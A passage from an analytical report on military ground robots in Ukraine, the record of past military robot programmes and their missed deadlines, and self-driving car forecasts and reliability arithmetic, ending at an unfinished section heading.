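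No independent source has confirmed the number of robots or the result, and the Ukrainian command had not commented publicly on the action by 6 November. It is unclear whether Ukrainian infantry took part. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that Russian drones won, but expects this to matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots. At the marketplace price, 28 vehicles would cost about $320,000 without weapons, so Ukraine could afford to try again. A larger attack might still fail the same way if the defenders can see slow vehicles crossing open ground and have enough drones to stop them.

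### How much the robots do by themselves

Headlines about autonomous missions in Ukraine tend to overstate what happened. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) reports that a vehicle operated by the Lava regiment of the Khartiia corps drove itself for 93% of a 20-kilometre route in the Kharkiv sector, and an operator drove the other 1.4 kilometres. The regiment gave this account in late October, but in November 2026 several outlets reported that the robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres in combat without human intervention. UA.News called it the first such mission in the world.

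The preparation matters as much as the distance, because driving a route scanned in advance is much easier than finding a way across unknown ground. Before the mission, a separate system travelled the route and made a three-dimensional model of the terrain with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. During the drive, the software used the robot's cameras to recognise the road, its edges and any obstacles, and chose how to steer around them. The operator could still change the route or set the speed for each section. The model would not include a fresh shell crater or a newly laid mine.

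It was still an advance, because the software makes the robot less dependent on a continuous link, including the Starlink satellite connection that many crews rely on. The commander of Lava's robot battalion says the operator is becoming a dispatcher instead of a driver, and he eventually wants one person to supervise several vehicles. That would matter more to an army short of soldiers than removing the operator from a single trip.

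The Ukrainian manufacturer Tencore claims an earlier "world first" with its own navigation module, AI KIT. In late August 2026 the Achilles brigade used the module on a combat mission whose route took 17 hours, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). Off-road, the system looks for a passable path or for tracks left by other vehicles. It uses the size and nature of an obstacle, such as a fallen tree, to decide whether the robot can continue, and doesn't have to recognise what the obstacle is.

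One of the brigade's operators told LB.ua that when the video link drops, a robot may stop somewhere exposed, and the crew may lose it. Software that keeps the robot moving during the outage can save the vehicle and its cargo, especially as missions can last up to a day and a half. Tencore told Militarnyi that most of the missions its customers request require movement without operator input, communications or GPS, but that it was still working on this ability.

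These modules are also rare. By November 2026 Tencore had delivered just over 20 and was preparing another 210, according to LB.ua's *Tencore готує до серійного виробництва модулі AI KIT для автономного керування НРК* (2026). The combined total is about 1% of the 22,000 UGVs the ministry had contracted by August. The share should rise, because in December Tencore made AI KIT standard equipment on its new TerMIT 2.0 robots. The company describes AI KIT as a system that assists the operator, which seems accurate.

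Most missions still need a lot of human work. A soldier near Kostiantynivka, quoted in The Independent, first flies a drone along the planned route to look for obstacles and mines, then steers the robot from a basement. Crews also keep backup radios and fly relays in case the main link fails. Kirichenko argues that ground robots are harder to jam than flying drones, while Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence ministry, says they are much harder to communicate with than flying drones. Both could be right, since terrain can cut a ground robot's link without any jamming.

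AI software is also used with the robots' guns, mainly to help operators find targets. The Ukrainian company DevDroid has added AI that uses several cameras, including thermal ones, to detect and identify enemy soldiers at longer range. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes target-recognition modules that companies can build into turrets on ground robots. A turret that recognises a person and keeps its gun pointed at him has most of the parts of an autonomous weapon. But neither source documents a ground robot that decided by itself to fire in combat, and the Ukrainian Land Forces' *Unmanned and Robotic Systems* describes the army's combat robots as remotely controlled. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* stated in April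 2026 that systems that could find, select and attack targets on their own did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield.

This could change fairly quickly if commanders want it to. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the defence ministry's AI centre, says the future belongs to autonomous systems, but that Ukraine's aim is effectiveness rather than 100% autonomy. He told AP that it may take several more years to integrate AI fully across the battlefield.

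### The plan to replace infantry

The 3rd Army Corps has set the most ambitious target. In March 2026 its commander, Andrii Biletsky, argued that ground robots could replace up to a third of the infantry on the line of contact (Kohanets, *Ground Robots Could Replace One-Third of Troops*). At a security forum in Odesa that opened in late May, his adviser Vladyslav Sobolevsky said the corps planned to replace part of its infantry by the end of 2026 (Online.UA, *The Third Army Corps plans to replace part of the NRK infantry*). Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it* puts the share at roughly 30%.

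With only weeks left in the year, it is hard to say how close the corps is to its target, because there is no clear criterion for meeting it. The Lowy Institute reports a weaker version, in which units that use robots well could reduce their need for front-line infantry by "up to 30%", and any reduction at all would satisfy that. Robots handle 70% of front-line logistics in the 3rd Assault Brigade, according to one of its colonels, so the corps may be near its goal if the soldiers who used to carry those supplies count as infantry. If the target means that robots hold 30% of the positions, the public evidence is far from enough to show the corps has met it. The machine gun at the intersection is one position, and there seems to be no public count of others like it.

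Kirichenko doubts that robots can replace infantry at all with present technology. He argues that when small groups of Russian soldiers slip into a town, Ukraine needs people to clear the buildings and hold the ground. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, says robots already take some people off the front line but doesn't think they can replace soldiers at scale. The RAND commentary adds that infantry can climb, jump and wade where wheels and tracks get stuck.

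The 45-day mission is some evidence that a robot can hold ground, at least at a road junction with drones overhead, but not that it can clear buildings. Even a robot that holds a position does not free a whole soldier, because somebody has to operate it, repair it and bring it ammunition. Those people are safer than they would be in a trench, which is a very good reason to use robots, but an army short of people still has to fill those jobs.

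### Money for humanoids

Ukraine is also interested in humanoid robots. Gwara Media's *Ukraine to hold grant competition for developing humanoid robots for Ukrainian military* reports that in July 2026 Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, announced a grant competition for military humanoids. Euromaidan Press calls it the first state programme to treat combat humanoids as a separate category. Developers may start with simple platforms and improve them in stages, and the programme doesn't commit Ukraine to deploying any.

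The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects* lists humanoids among the priorities for planned competitions worth a little over 100 million hryvnias in total (about $2.4 million). That is a tenth of the value of Foundation's American research contracts, and humanoids would share it with laser air defence, radars and other projects. In the first half of 2026 the ministry approved 67 new models of ground robot for military use, none of which walked on two legs. Ukraine seems to regard humanoids as worth a small investment while it buys wheeled and tracked robots for the current war.

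### Which milestones Ukraine has reached

Ukraine has met milestone 1, the regular use of teleoperated armed ground robots in combat. Units such as NC13 specialise in them. The robots have attacked positions, held one for weeks and fought across several seasons. Armed robots are still a small part of a fleet that mostly hauls supplies, but the milestone only requires regular use in combat.

Milestone 2 is partly met. Robots have driven themselves many kilometres through contested areas, but in the best-documented case the route had been scanned in advance and an operator drove part of the way. A mission over unscanned ground, with the link cut and no help from the operator, would be much stronger evidence, particularly if ordinary units could repeat it. Tencore plans to present a version of AI KIT with more memory and more complex AI models in spring 2027, so such missions could plausibly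 follow within a year or two.

Judging by the public evidence, milestone 3 has not been met, though a secret or unnoticed case is possible. Milestone 4 has not been met either, because the Phantoms that went to Ukraine carried supplies and mapped buildings.

No robot in the war comes close to milestone 5. The growth in missions is poor evidence that one soon will, because an army can double its supply runs by adding vehicles and operators, without making any robot more capable. Ukraine's large orders don't bring milestone 6 much closer either. They show that factories can make simple ground robots by the tens of thousands, but nobody yet has a design for a robot infantry soldier that those factories could build.

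## Military robot programmes since 2001 and their deadlines

Ukraine built up its fleet of ground robots in about three years of war. Armies at peace have been setting target dates for such robots since October 2000, when the US Congress asked for a third of the Army's new combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The table lists the main official dates.

| Statement | Deadline | Position in December 2026 | Delay |
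|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, US Congress: one-third of operational ground combat vehicles unmanned | 2015 | Missed | 11 years so far |
| 2003, US Army: first units with Future Combat Systems, including armed UGVs | About 2010 | The Pentagon cancelled the programme in 2009 | Never delivered |
| 2018, US Army project manager: robots in every Army formation | 2023 | Too vague to settle | Unclear |
| 2020, head of the British armed forces: perhaps 30,000 robots in an army of 120,000 | The 2030s | Open | None yet |
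| 2023, Pentagon: thousands of cheap autonomous systems (Replicator) | August 2025 | Hundreds delivered around the deadline, with no known ground robots | Unknown, because the total is secret |
| By 2025, US Army: a fleet of Robotic Combat Vehicles | 2028 | The Army cancelled the programme in 2025 | Will not arrive |

### A third of combat vehicles by 2015

The U.S. Congress set its goal in section 220 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2001, *Public Law 106–398*, which calls for remotely controlled technology such that "by 2015, one-third of the operational ground combat vehicles are unmanned". The goal was less demanding than it may sound today, because remote control counted as well as autonomy. But the armed forces had to be able to recover and reuse a vehicle, so the UGVs that Ukrainian units blow up inside Russian dugouts would not have qualified.

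The law also defined "operational ground combat vehicles" as those the Army bought through one programme, Future Combat Systems (FCS). FCS was a plan to replace much of the Army's heavy armour with lighter vehicles, drones and UGVs that shared a network. The lighter vehicles were meant to survive by finding the enemy first. The planned UGVs included an Armed Robotic Vehicle, a wheeled vehicle called MULE to carry supplies or weapons, and a small robot that a soldier could carry.

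In 2003 the Army expected its first FCS units in about 2010, and a year later it moved that date back by about four years. It dropped the Armed Robotic Vehicle in 2007 to save money. Defense Secretary Robert Gates cancelled FCS as a whole in 2009, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle (OMFV) Program* (2019) attributes the cancellation to programmatic and cost reasons. Gates's main complaint was that the design of the crewed vehicles didn't take account of the damage roadside bombs were doing to American vehicles in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the robots lost their programme partly because of the vehicles they were supposed to accompany. The only UGV to reach soldiers was the small portable one, which was unarmed.

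After the cancellation, no remaining vehicles fitted the law's definition, but nobody took this to mean that the goal had lapsed. As the deadline approached, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, said the service would fall well short, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult.

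Congress had also set a goal for a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010. The armed forces missed that goal too, although by then they were flying armed Predator and Reaper drones over Afghanistan. Unmanned aircraft had become important in war as soon as Congress expected, but they were not the deep-strike aircraft it had planned for.

### Armed robots in Iraq and Syria

In 2007 the US Army sent three armed ground robots, called SWORDS, to Iraq. Each was a small tracked bomb-disposal robot with a machine gun on top, and a soldier steered it and fired the gun by radio. The soldiers kept the robots mainly in fixed positions behind sandbags and never fired the guns at an enemy.

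In 2008 Kevin Fahey, the Army official responsible for ground-force equipment, said that a SWORDS gun had moved without a command. The faults had occurred during testing before the deployment, and no one was hurt. But Fahey warned that after one really bad incident, an army might have to wait 10 or 20 years to try again, and the Army did not expand the project.

The hardware for a teleoperated armed robot existed in 2007, but armies did not use such robots regularly in combat until the war in Ukraine, well over 15 years later. Foundation's two Phantoms in Ukraine are a similar first deployment, and the delay after SWORDS is a good reason not to assume that regular use will follow soon.

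Russia's Uran-9 was far more ambitious. It weighs about ten tonnes and carries a 30-millimetre cannon and anti-tank missiles, so it resembles a small tank without a crew. Russia tried it in Syria, and in 2018 researchers from a defence ministry institute described the results at a conference in St Petersburg:

- **Communication.** In built-up areas the operators could control the vehicle at only 300 to 500 metres, when they were supposed to have several kilometres. They lost contact for up to a minute on 17 occasions and for up to an hour and a half on two.
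- **Sensing.** The operators could pick out targets at about two kilometres, half the planned distance.
- **Firing.** The cannon responded late several times and failed outright once. The vehicle also couldn't fire accurately on the move, which a tank has to do to survive.

The running gear also broke down. One of the researchers, Andrei Anisimov, concluded that UGVs would need another 10 to 15 years before they could handle conventional combat. Russia still accepted the Uran-9 into service a few months later, so an army's announcement that it has adopted a robot is weak evidence that the robot works.

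Anisimov's forecast pointed to a date between 2028 and 2033. That could still prove right, or even too early, for a robot like the Uran-9, which was meant to advance and fight much as a tank does. Ukrainian units were already attacking positions with armed UGVs by 2025, earlier than he forecast, but those robots do a simpler job.

### Robots in every formation

In 2018, Bryan McVeigh forecast that every US Army formation would have robots within five years. Some later evidence counts against a generous reading of that forecast. In the transcript of the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), T. S. Allen, a former Pentagon official, describes a commander who took over a brigade, a unit of several thousand soldiers, in about 2024. The brigade had no modern drones, only a couple of old surveillance systems. McVeigh may still have been right if a few bomb-disposal robots are enough,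 but then his forecast was of little use for predicting how the Army would fight.

General Sir Nick Carter, then head of the British armed forces, was more tentative. He told Sky News in November 2020 that he suspected the army of the 2030s could be 120,000 strong, and that 30,000 of these might be robots. This was not a plan, and he did not say what would count as a robot. Britain could reach the number with orders the size of Ukraine's in 2026 if small supply vehicles count, but if a robot has to replace a soldier, the forecast is close to milestone 5.

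The US Army meanwhile made another attempt at an unmanned combat vehicle. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program*, the Army planned light, medium and heavy versions, and in January 2020 announced awards for the first prototypes. The heavy version was meant to be as survivable as a crewed vehicle. A medium prototype fired live rounds in June 2021, but the Army then postponed that version to focus on the light one, as Janes' *US Army ‘defers' Robotic Combat Vehicle-Medium fleet development* reports. Four teams later competed to build a single common vehicle.

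Textron's Ripsaw M3 won the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle competition in March 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* (2025). The Army intended to field the vehicles in 2028. Manufacturers were already worried about the Army's piecemeal purchasing and its plan to write the autonomy software itself instead of looking for a commercial product. Within about two months the Army had announced a large reorganisation, and a general told his staff that work on the vehicle would probably stop (Breaking Defense's *Army to cancel planned Robotic Combat Vehicle award, pause howitzer competition*). The work stopped five years after the first prototype awards.

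By August 2025 the US Army had a successor project, this time with a price limit of $650,000 per vehicle, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*. That amount would buy 57 ground robots at the average price on Ukraine's official marketplace. The American vehicle would be much heavier and better protected, so the two are not substitutes. Still, an army can afford to lose very few vehicles at $650,000 each.

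### Replicator

In August 2023 the Pentagon made a promise that closely resembles the claim that robot soldiers are two years away. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator, an initiative to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. It had strong support from senior officials. *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023) gives the goal as "attritable, autonomous systems at a scale of multiple thousands" in several domains within 18 to 24 months. "Attritable" means cheap enough to lose. Hicks also asked her audience to imagine fleets of ground systems that would carry supplies, scout ahead of troops or guard bases.

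A year later Hicks still said that production was on track, according to Responsible Statecraft. By the August 2025 deadline, the armed forces had received hundreds of systems. Allen, who directed the first phase of Replicator until early that summer, told the Brookings audience that his team had delivered hundreds of drones by the time he left. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports similar accounts from several current and former officials. The exact figure is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Allen left a couple of months before the deadline, so the August total was probably somewhat higher than the one he gave.

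Replicator's goal was to field the systems by a set date, so those still being built did not count towards it. Allen nevertheless considered the mission accomplished, because thousands more were on contract and in production. His claim that Replicator gave many units their first modern drones was better supported. He also thought that forces fighting on land probably needed about ten times as many as it had delivered.

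None of the systems the Pentagon has named for its Replicator programme is a ground robot. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists two loitering munitions, the Switchblade 600 and the Altius-600, which circle before diving at a target. It also lists two models of reconnaissance drone, unnamed uncrewed boats and systems for shooting down drones, and mentions reports of an underwater vehicle. Some purchases remain secret, so a classified ground robot is possible. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024) describes the secret part of the second batch as including long-range strike weapons and uncrewed vessels.

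Some of the delay came from the technology. An uncrewed boat drifted off after its steering failed, according to DroneXL's *Pentagon AI drone program faces major setbacks* (2025), citing a Wall Street Journal report. Aditi Kumar, who helped design Replicator, defended such accidents at Brookings as a normal part of testing. She also said that the team had deliberately spent some of its money on new designs that might not be produced in large numbers within two years.

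Even the finished designs took time to produce. The Switchblade 600 was already in use in Ukraine when Replicator chose it, but Kumar recalled that production was still in single digits. The Pentagon could choose existing weapons in domains where autonomy is easier than on the ground, and it still appears to have missed its target number. This is quite discouraging for anyone who expects robot infantry in two years, because a humanoid that can fight has yet to be invented.

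Supporters argue that Replicator changed how the Pentagon buys equipment. About three-quarters of the more than 30 companies it had contracted by November 2024 were not traditional defence suppliers. That may shorten the next programme, though the Pentagon has repeatedly reassigned the work since. In 2025 it moved Replicator to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command. In October 2026 an official said that a Task Force Autonomous Warfare was absorbing the DAWG, according to UA.News' *Pentagon incorporates DAWG into new autonomous warfare group*.

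The task force is supposed to prepare for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command has a target date of 1 October 2027 and needs legislation from Congress. Hegseth also announced new military careers for specialists in autonomous warfare.

The Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for the DAWG in fiscal 2027, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. That is 237 times the group's 2026 budget. Most of the increase is probably not new spending on the DAWG's own projects, because the request combines the department's unmanned efforts, including training and maintenance. The group would have up to five years to spend the money. Congress had not approved the request by mid-October, and it is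 unclear how much would go to ground robots.

### Armed robot dogs

Armed quadrupeds are at an earlier stage than armed UGVs. In October 2021, Ghost Robotics showed one of its robot dogs with a rifle on its back at an Army trade show in Washington. In 2023, US Marines at a training range fired an anti-tank rocket launcher from a robot dog. In 2024, Marine special operations forces were evaluating robot dogs with gun mounts that use AI to detect and track targets but leave the decision to fire to a person. The Army also took an armed robot dog to Saudi Arabia that year to test it against drones.

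China has been more eager to show its armed robot dogs in public. State television showed one carrying an automatic rifle in a joint exercise with Cambodia in May 2024. Later that year a state-owned arms maker presented a heavier "robot wolf", and the military included robot wolves in its September 2025 parade in Beijing. Footage from exercises has shown them advancing with infantry.

These are all tests, exercises or displays. The videos show that mounting a gun on a commercial quadruped is fairly easy, but not how far the robots can walk with a gun and ammunition or how often they hit their targets. In 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics and China's Unitree, promised not to arm their general-purpose robots. The robot in the Cambodian exercise looked like a Unitree model. The company said it did not sell to the Chinese military, but anyone can buy such a robot and resell it.

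### What the war in Ukraine has changed

The American and Russian projects ran into several of the same problems, and Ukraine has dealt with some of them much better than others.

The biggest change is that Ukraine urgently needs ground robots. In 2007 an American commander in Iraq could send infantry where a SWORDS might have gone, and he probably worried more about a gun malfunctioning near his own soldiers than about doing without the robot. A Ukrainian commander who is losing trucks has good reason to accept a vehicle that often fails. The US Army made a similar choice when it had a comparable need. While FCS was failing, it sent thousands of bomb-disposal robots to Iraq and Afghanistan, because otherwise a person would have had to walk up to the bomb. Armies at peace lack this urgent need, even if they study the war in Ukraine.

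Procurement has improved in Ukraine, where units order cheap robots through an online market and can report faults to manufacturers within days. American procurement remains slow. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in July 2026 that major weapons programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The headline of Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) wrongly presents this as a delay, when it is the whole time from start to delivery. A small UGV needs less time than a submarine, but even the Pentagon's faster route for prototypes allows up to five years, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that some programmes had entered it with immature technology that would take longer. A new American ground robot that needs research would have to be developed exceptionally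 quickly to reach soldiers in two years.

Ukraine also found a better way to fit robots into the rest of an army. The Uran-9 had to see, move and shoot largely by itself, like a tank. Ukrainian crews find the enemy with flying drones and use the ground robot for what it does well, carrying a gun or explosives somewhere dangerous. Other armies could copy this within a few years if they bought enough robots and trained enough crews, and Hegseth's new careers are a step towards that.

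Robots still lose contact with their operators. Satellite connections and relay drones let operators work from much further away than the few hundred metres the Uran-9 managed in built-up areas, but these links depend on equipment the enemy can attack. The problem of terrain has changed least, as wheels and tracks still sink into mud as they did in 2001. On the worst parts of the front, Ukrainian crews deal with this mainly by sending more robots.

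The old American record is therefore probably too pessimistic a guide to cheap, remote-controlled UGVs in an army at war. It is a better guide to what an army at peace can buy in two years. A robot would still need software to search a house without an operator, and neither Ukraine's purchasing system nor its tactics provide that.

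## Self-driving cars and their promised dates

Self-driving cars are the best civilian test of how far to trust forecasts about autonomy on the ground, because the public record of what companies promised is unusually good. Companies have also probably spent more on them than on any other machine that navigates on land by itself.

The modern effort began with the American military. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a race in the Mojave Desert in March 2004, partly to help the armed forces meet Congress's 2015 goal for unmanned vehicles. Fifteen vehicles set out on a course of about 142 miles without drivers or remote control. None finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after just over seven miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course. In November 2007, six completed a 60-mile course on the streets of a disused air base,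 where they had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars.

Anyone who extended that trend in 2007 would have expected driverless taxis within a few years, but the air base had no children, cyclists or roadworks that the organisers hadn't planned. Google hired several of the competitors and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo, now Google's sister company. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, almost 13 years after the race.

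### The promises of 2015 to 2020

Most of the famous forecasts date from the years in between. Some use "level 4", which means a car needs no human driver within a limited area or in certain weather, or "level 5", which means it needs none anywhere.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Elon Musk, chief executive of Tesla: "complete autonomy in approximately two years" | Nine years overdue |
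| August 2016 | Ford: a "high-volume, fully autonomous" level 4 vehicle in a ride service in 2021 | Ford gave up on its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| October 2016 | Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
| November 2017 | General Motors: commercial robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise started charging for driverless rides in 2022, and GM shut the service down in 2024 |
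| March 2018 | Waymo: up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production, in service from 2020 | About 4,000 cars of all models |
| April 2019 | Musk: "over a million robotaxis on the road" in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 |
| July 2020 | Musk: "basic functionality for level 5 autonomy complete this year" | Missed |

In December 2015, Musk told Fortune that self-driving cars were about two years away, the same horizon as in the claim about robot soldiers. He also called autonomy "a much easier problem than people think it is". Tesla first ran cars without a supervisor inside in January 2026, in one city, so the forecast was eight years late even on a very generous reading.

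The roboticist Rodney Brooks tracks 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that senior executives made around 2017. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reports that 18 of them had reached their target dates by the end of 2025, and that none of those 18 had come true. Brooks chose the forecasts himself and judges them strictly, but the record would still be very poor if two or three more were counted as correct.

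Waymo's recent promises have been much more reliable. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025, as promised, and planned to add five more cities in 2026. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports that it had added eight by 1 September. This is probably because Waymo was expanding a service that already worked, whereas the carmakers of 2016 were setting dates for technology they had yet to develop. Foundation's dates for armed humanoids are also for technology that has yet to be developed.

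### Robotaxis in late 2026

By December 2026 Waymo operated in 15 markets and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Herger relays Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, with only dozens in some of the newer cities. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo wants to double its fleet to 8,000 by the end of 2026 and reach 20,000 a year later. That would give Waymo the fleet it described in 2018, about five years late.

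Waymo's cars also appear to be safe. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). These are the company's own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a crash rate about 65% below the human rate in 2025, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. But Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents.

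Tesla's driverless fleet is smaller than Waymo's but growing quickly. Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* counts about 25 driverless Teslas in Texas in April 2026. By the autumn Tesla had registered 158 Cybercabs there, which have no steering wheel or pedals, along with hundreds of ordinary cars that may carry a human monitor. Amazon's Zoox had about 100 vehicles nationwide. In October Musk claimed that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", after Tesla drove more driverless miles in Austin in one week than Waymo's weekly average there in the spring. *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week nationwide, about seven times Tesla's best week.

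Tesla customers' cars still need a driver. Musk said in July 2025 that some of them would drive unsupervised by the end of that year. Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026) reports that the date is now the second quarter of 2027, and only for cars that join Tesla's taxi network, within its operating zones. Companies often blame regulators for such delays, but Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says the main obstacles to expanding the taxi service are still technological, according to ABC Color's *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis a millones de vehículos* (2026).

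### The people behind the cars

None of these services works without people. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). When a car's software cannot determine what to do, it asks for help from an assistant, who looks at the car's camera images and suggests an answer but does not drive the car. The software can reject the suggestion. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a special team in the United States can move a stopped car. Waymo also pays gig workers for tasks such as closing doors that passengers leave open.

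*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that all seven companies the senator asked refused to disclose how often their cars ask for help. Brooks repeats a belief that it happens every few miles, but the real rate is probably lower, judging by Waymo's own numbers. Its cars drove about four million miles a week in February, or roughly 340 miles for each hour an assistant was on duty. At one question every five miles, each assistant would get 68 questions an hour, day and night. That would leave about 53 seconds for each question, with no breaks and no allowance for busy hours.

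The system broke down in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and so many requests came in at once that the assistants fell behind and waiting cars blocked junctions. Seventy people can support 3,000 cars only if the cars don't all need help at once.

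### Why the last per cent took longest

Suppose a robot must get all 100 steps of a task right, and a failure at one step doesn't affect the others. If it is 99% reliable at each step, it will complete the task about 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). A robot that fails at only 1% of steps would therefore fail at about 63% of such tasks. At 99.9% reliability per step, the completion rate rises to 90%, and at 99.99% it reaches 99%. A short demonstration would hardly reveal these differences, because even a robot that is 99% reliable per step completes ten steps in a row 90% of the time.

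If a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time notices and repairs nine out of ten of its failures, its reliability rises to 99.9% per step, and its chance of finishing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Waymo's remote assistants correct errors in roughly this way, which explains why a few dozen people can make such a difference.

Each further improvement is harder because the remaining failures come from rare situations. A car meets red lights all day, so engineers fix its mistakes with them early. But there are a great many rare situations, and a car that drives all day will keep meeting new ones. In 2026 Waymo recalled cars that had driven into flooded streets, and Zoox recalled more than a hundred that could not recognise smoke. Brooks saw another case outside his house, where a long load was hanging off the back of a delivery truck on a steep, narrow street. A Waymo tried three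 times to squeeze past while Brooks stood in its way. He thinks any human driver would have understood the scene and turned round.

Testing also gets harder as cars become more reliable. If a car has one serious failure every N miles on average, its chance of driving m miles without one is e<sup>−m/N</sup>, which falls to 5% when m is about 3N. So to show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once every N miles, a company has to drive it about 3N miles without a failure. Showing that a car is ten times more reliable takes ten times as many miles.

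Human drivers in Waymo's areas have a crash with injuries about every 265,000 miles. A company could show that its cars do better by driving about 800,000 miles without one. Deaths are much rarer, at roughly one for every 80 million miles on American roads, so the same test for deaths takes about 240 million miles. Waymo's cars have driven 271 million miles without a driver, which took more than five years. Tesla's had driven nearly two million by the end of September 2026, according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), which is far too few to judge their death rate. Even a hundred perfect rides are almost no evidence either way. The old miles also count for less if engineers change the software substantially.

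### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He led robotics research at MIT and co-founded iRobot, which made many of the bomb-disposal robots the US Army used in Iraq. He now runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has some commercial reason to doubt humanoids.

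He dates most of his predictions "no earlier than" a given year, some "by" a given year, and a few "not in my lifetime". He never changes the original wording, and once a prediction's date has passed he marks it as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He later added a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for developments that resemble what he said would take much longer but aren't quite what the companies had promised.

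Brooks was right that driverless taxis would not reach ten major American cities before 2025. They had reached about five by the end of 2025. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, posted in mid-2026, Brooks (2026) also says, ahead of the deadline, that he was right to predict they would not reach 50 before 2028. He expected Waymo to finish 2026 with ten cities, which meant it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. With 15 markets in December, it would have to more than triple, which still seems unlikely.

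His worst miss is a prediction that no driverless taxi service would let people choose where to get in and out before 2032. He admits that Waymo's service in San Francisco already looked and felt like that by the end of 2024. He hedges about whether the prediction failed, because people help the cars remotely and the cars are more restrictive than human drivers about where they stop. Both points are fair, but a passenger who can summon an empty car and ride home in it would probably say that the prediction failed. He was also too dismissive of Tesla. In January 2026 he wrote that its taxis without steering wheels were "years away from any realistic deployment", but they began carrying passengers in Austin that September, according to Engadget's *Tesla plans to start selling Cybercabs by the end of the year* (2026).

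The scoring favors pessimists, because a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" counts as accurate if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. Brooks said electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027. That prediction will count as correct even though the share in 2025 was under 9% and he now thinks he was wildly optimistic. While his record is good evidence that short deadlines usually fail, it is weak evidence about when technologies do arrive.

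Brooks attributes the delays to people confusing the speed of research with the speed of deployment. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he estimates that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread after it works, and that hardware takes longer because someone has to build the supply chains, maintenance and customer support. He saw a talk about a car driving itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987 and rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. Fourteen years later, Waymo has about 4,000 cars in a country with well over 200 million.

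Waymo's growth only partly supports him. The company took more than three years from its public launch to reach 50,000 rides a week, then increased them tenfold in about two more. Most of the wait came before the cars were reliable enough for Waymo to want more of them. Robot makers who plan for tens of thousands of machines next year are therefore assuming that they are already past that stage.

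### From taxis to weapons

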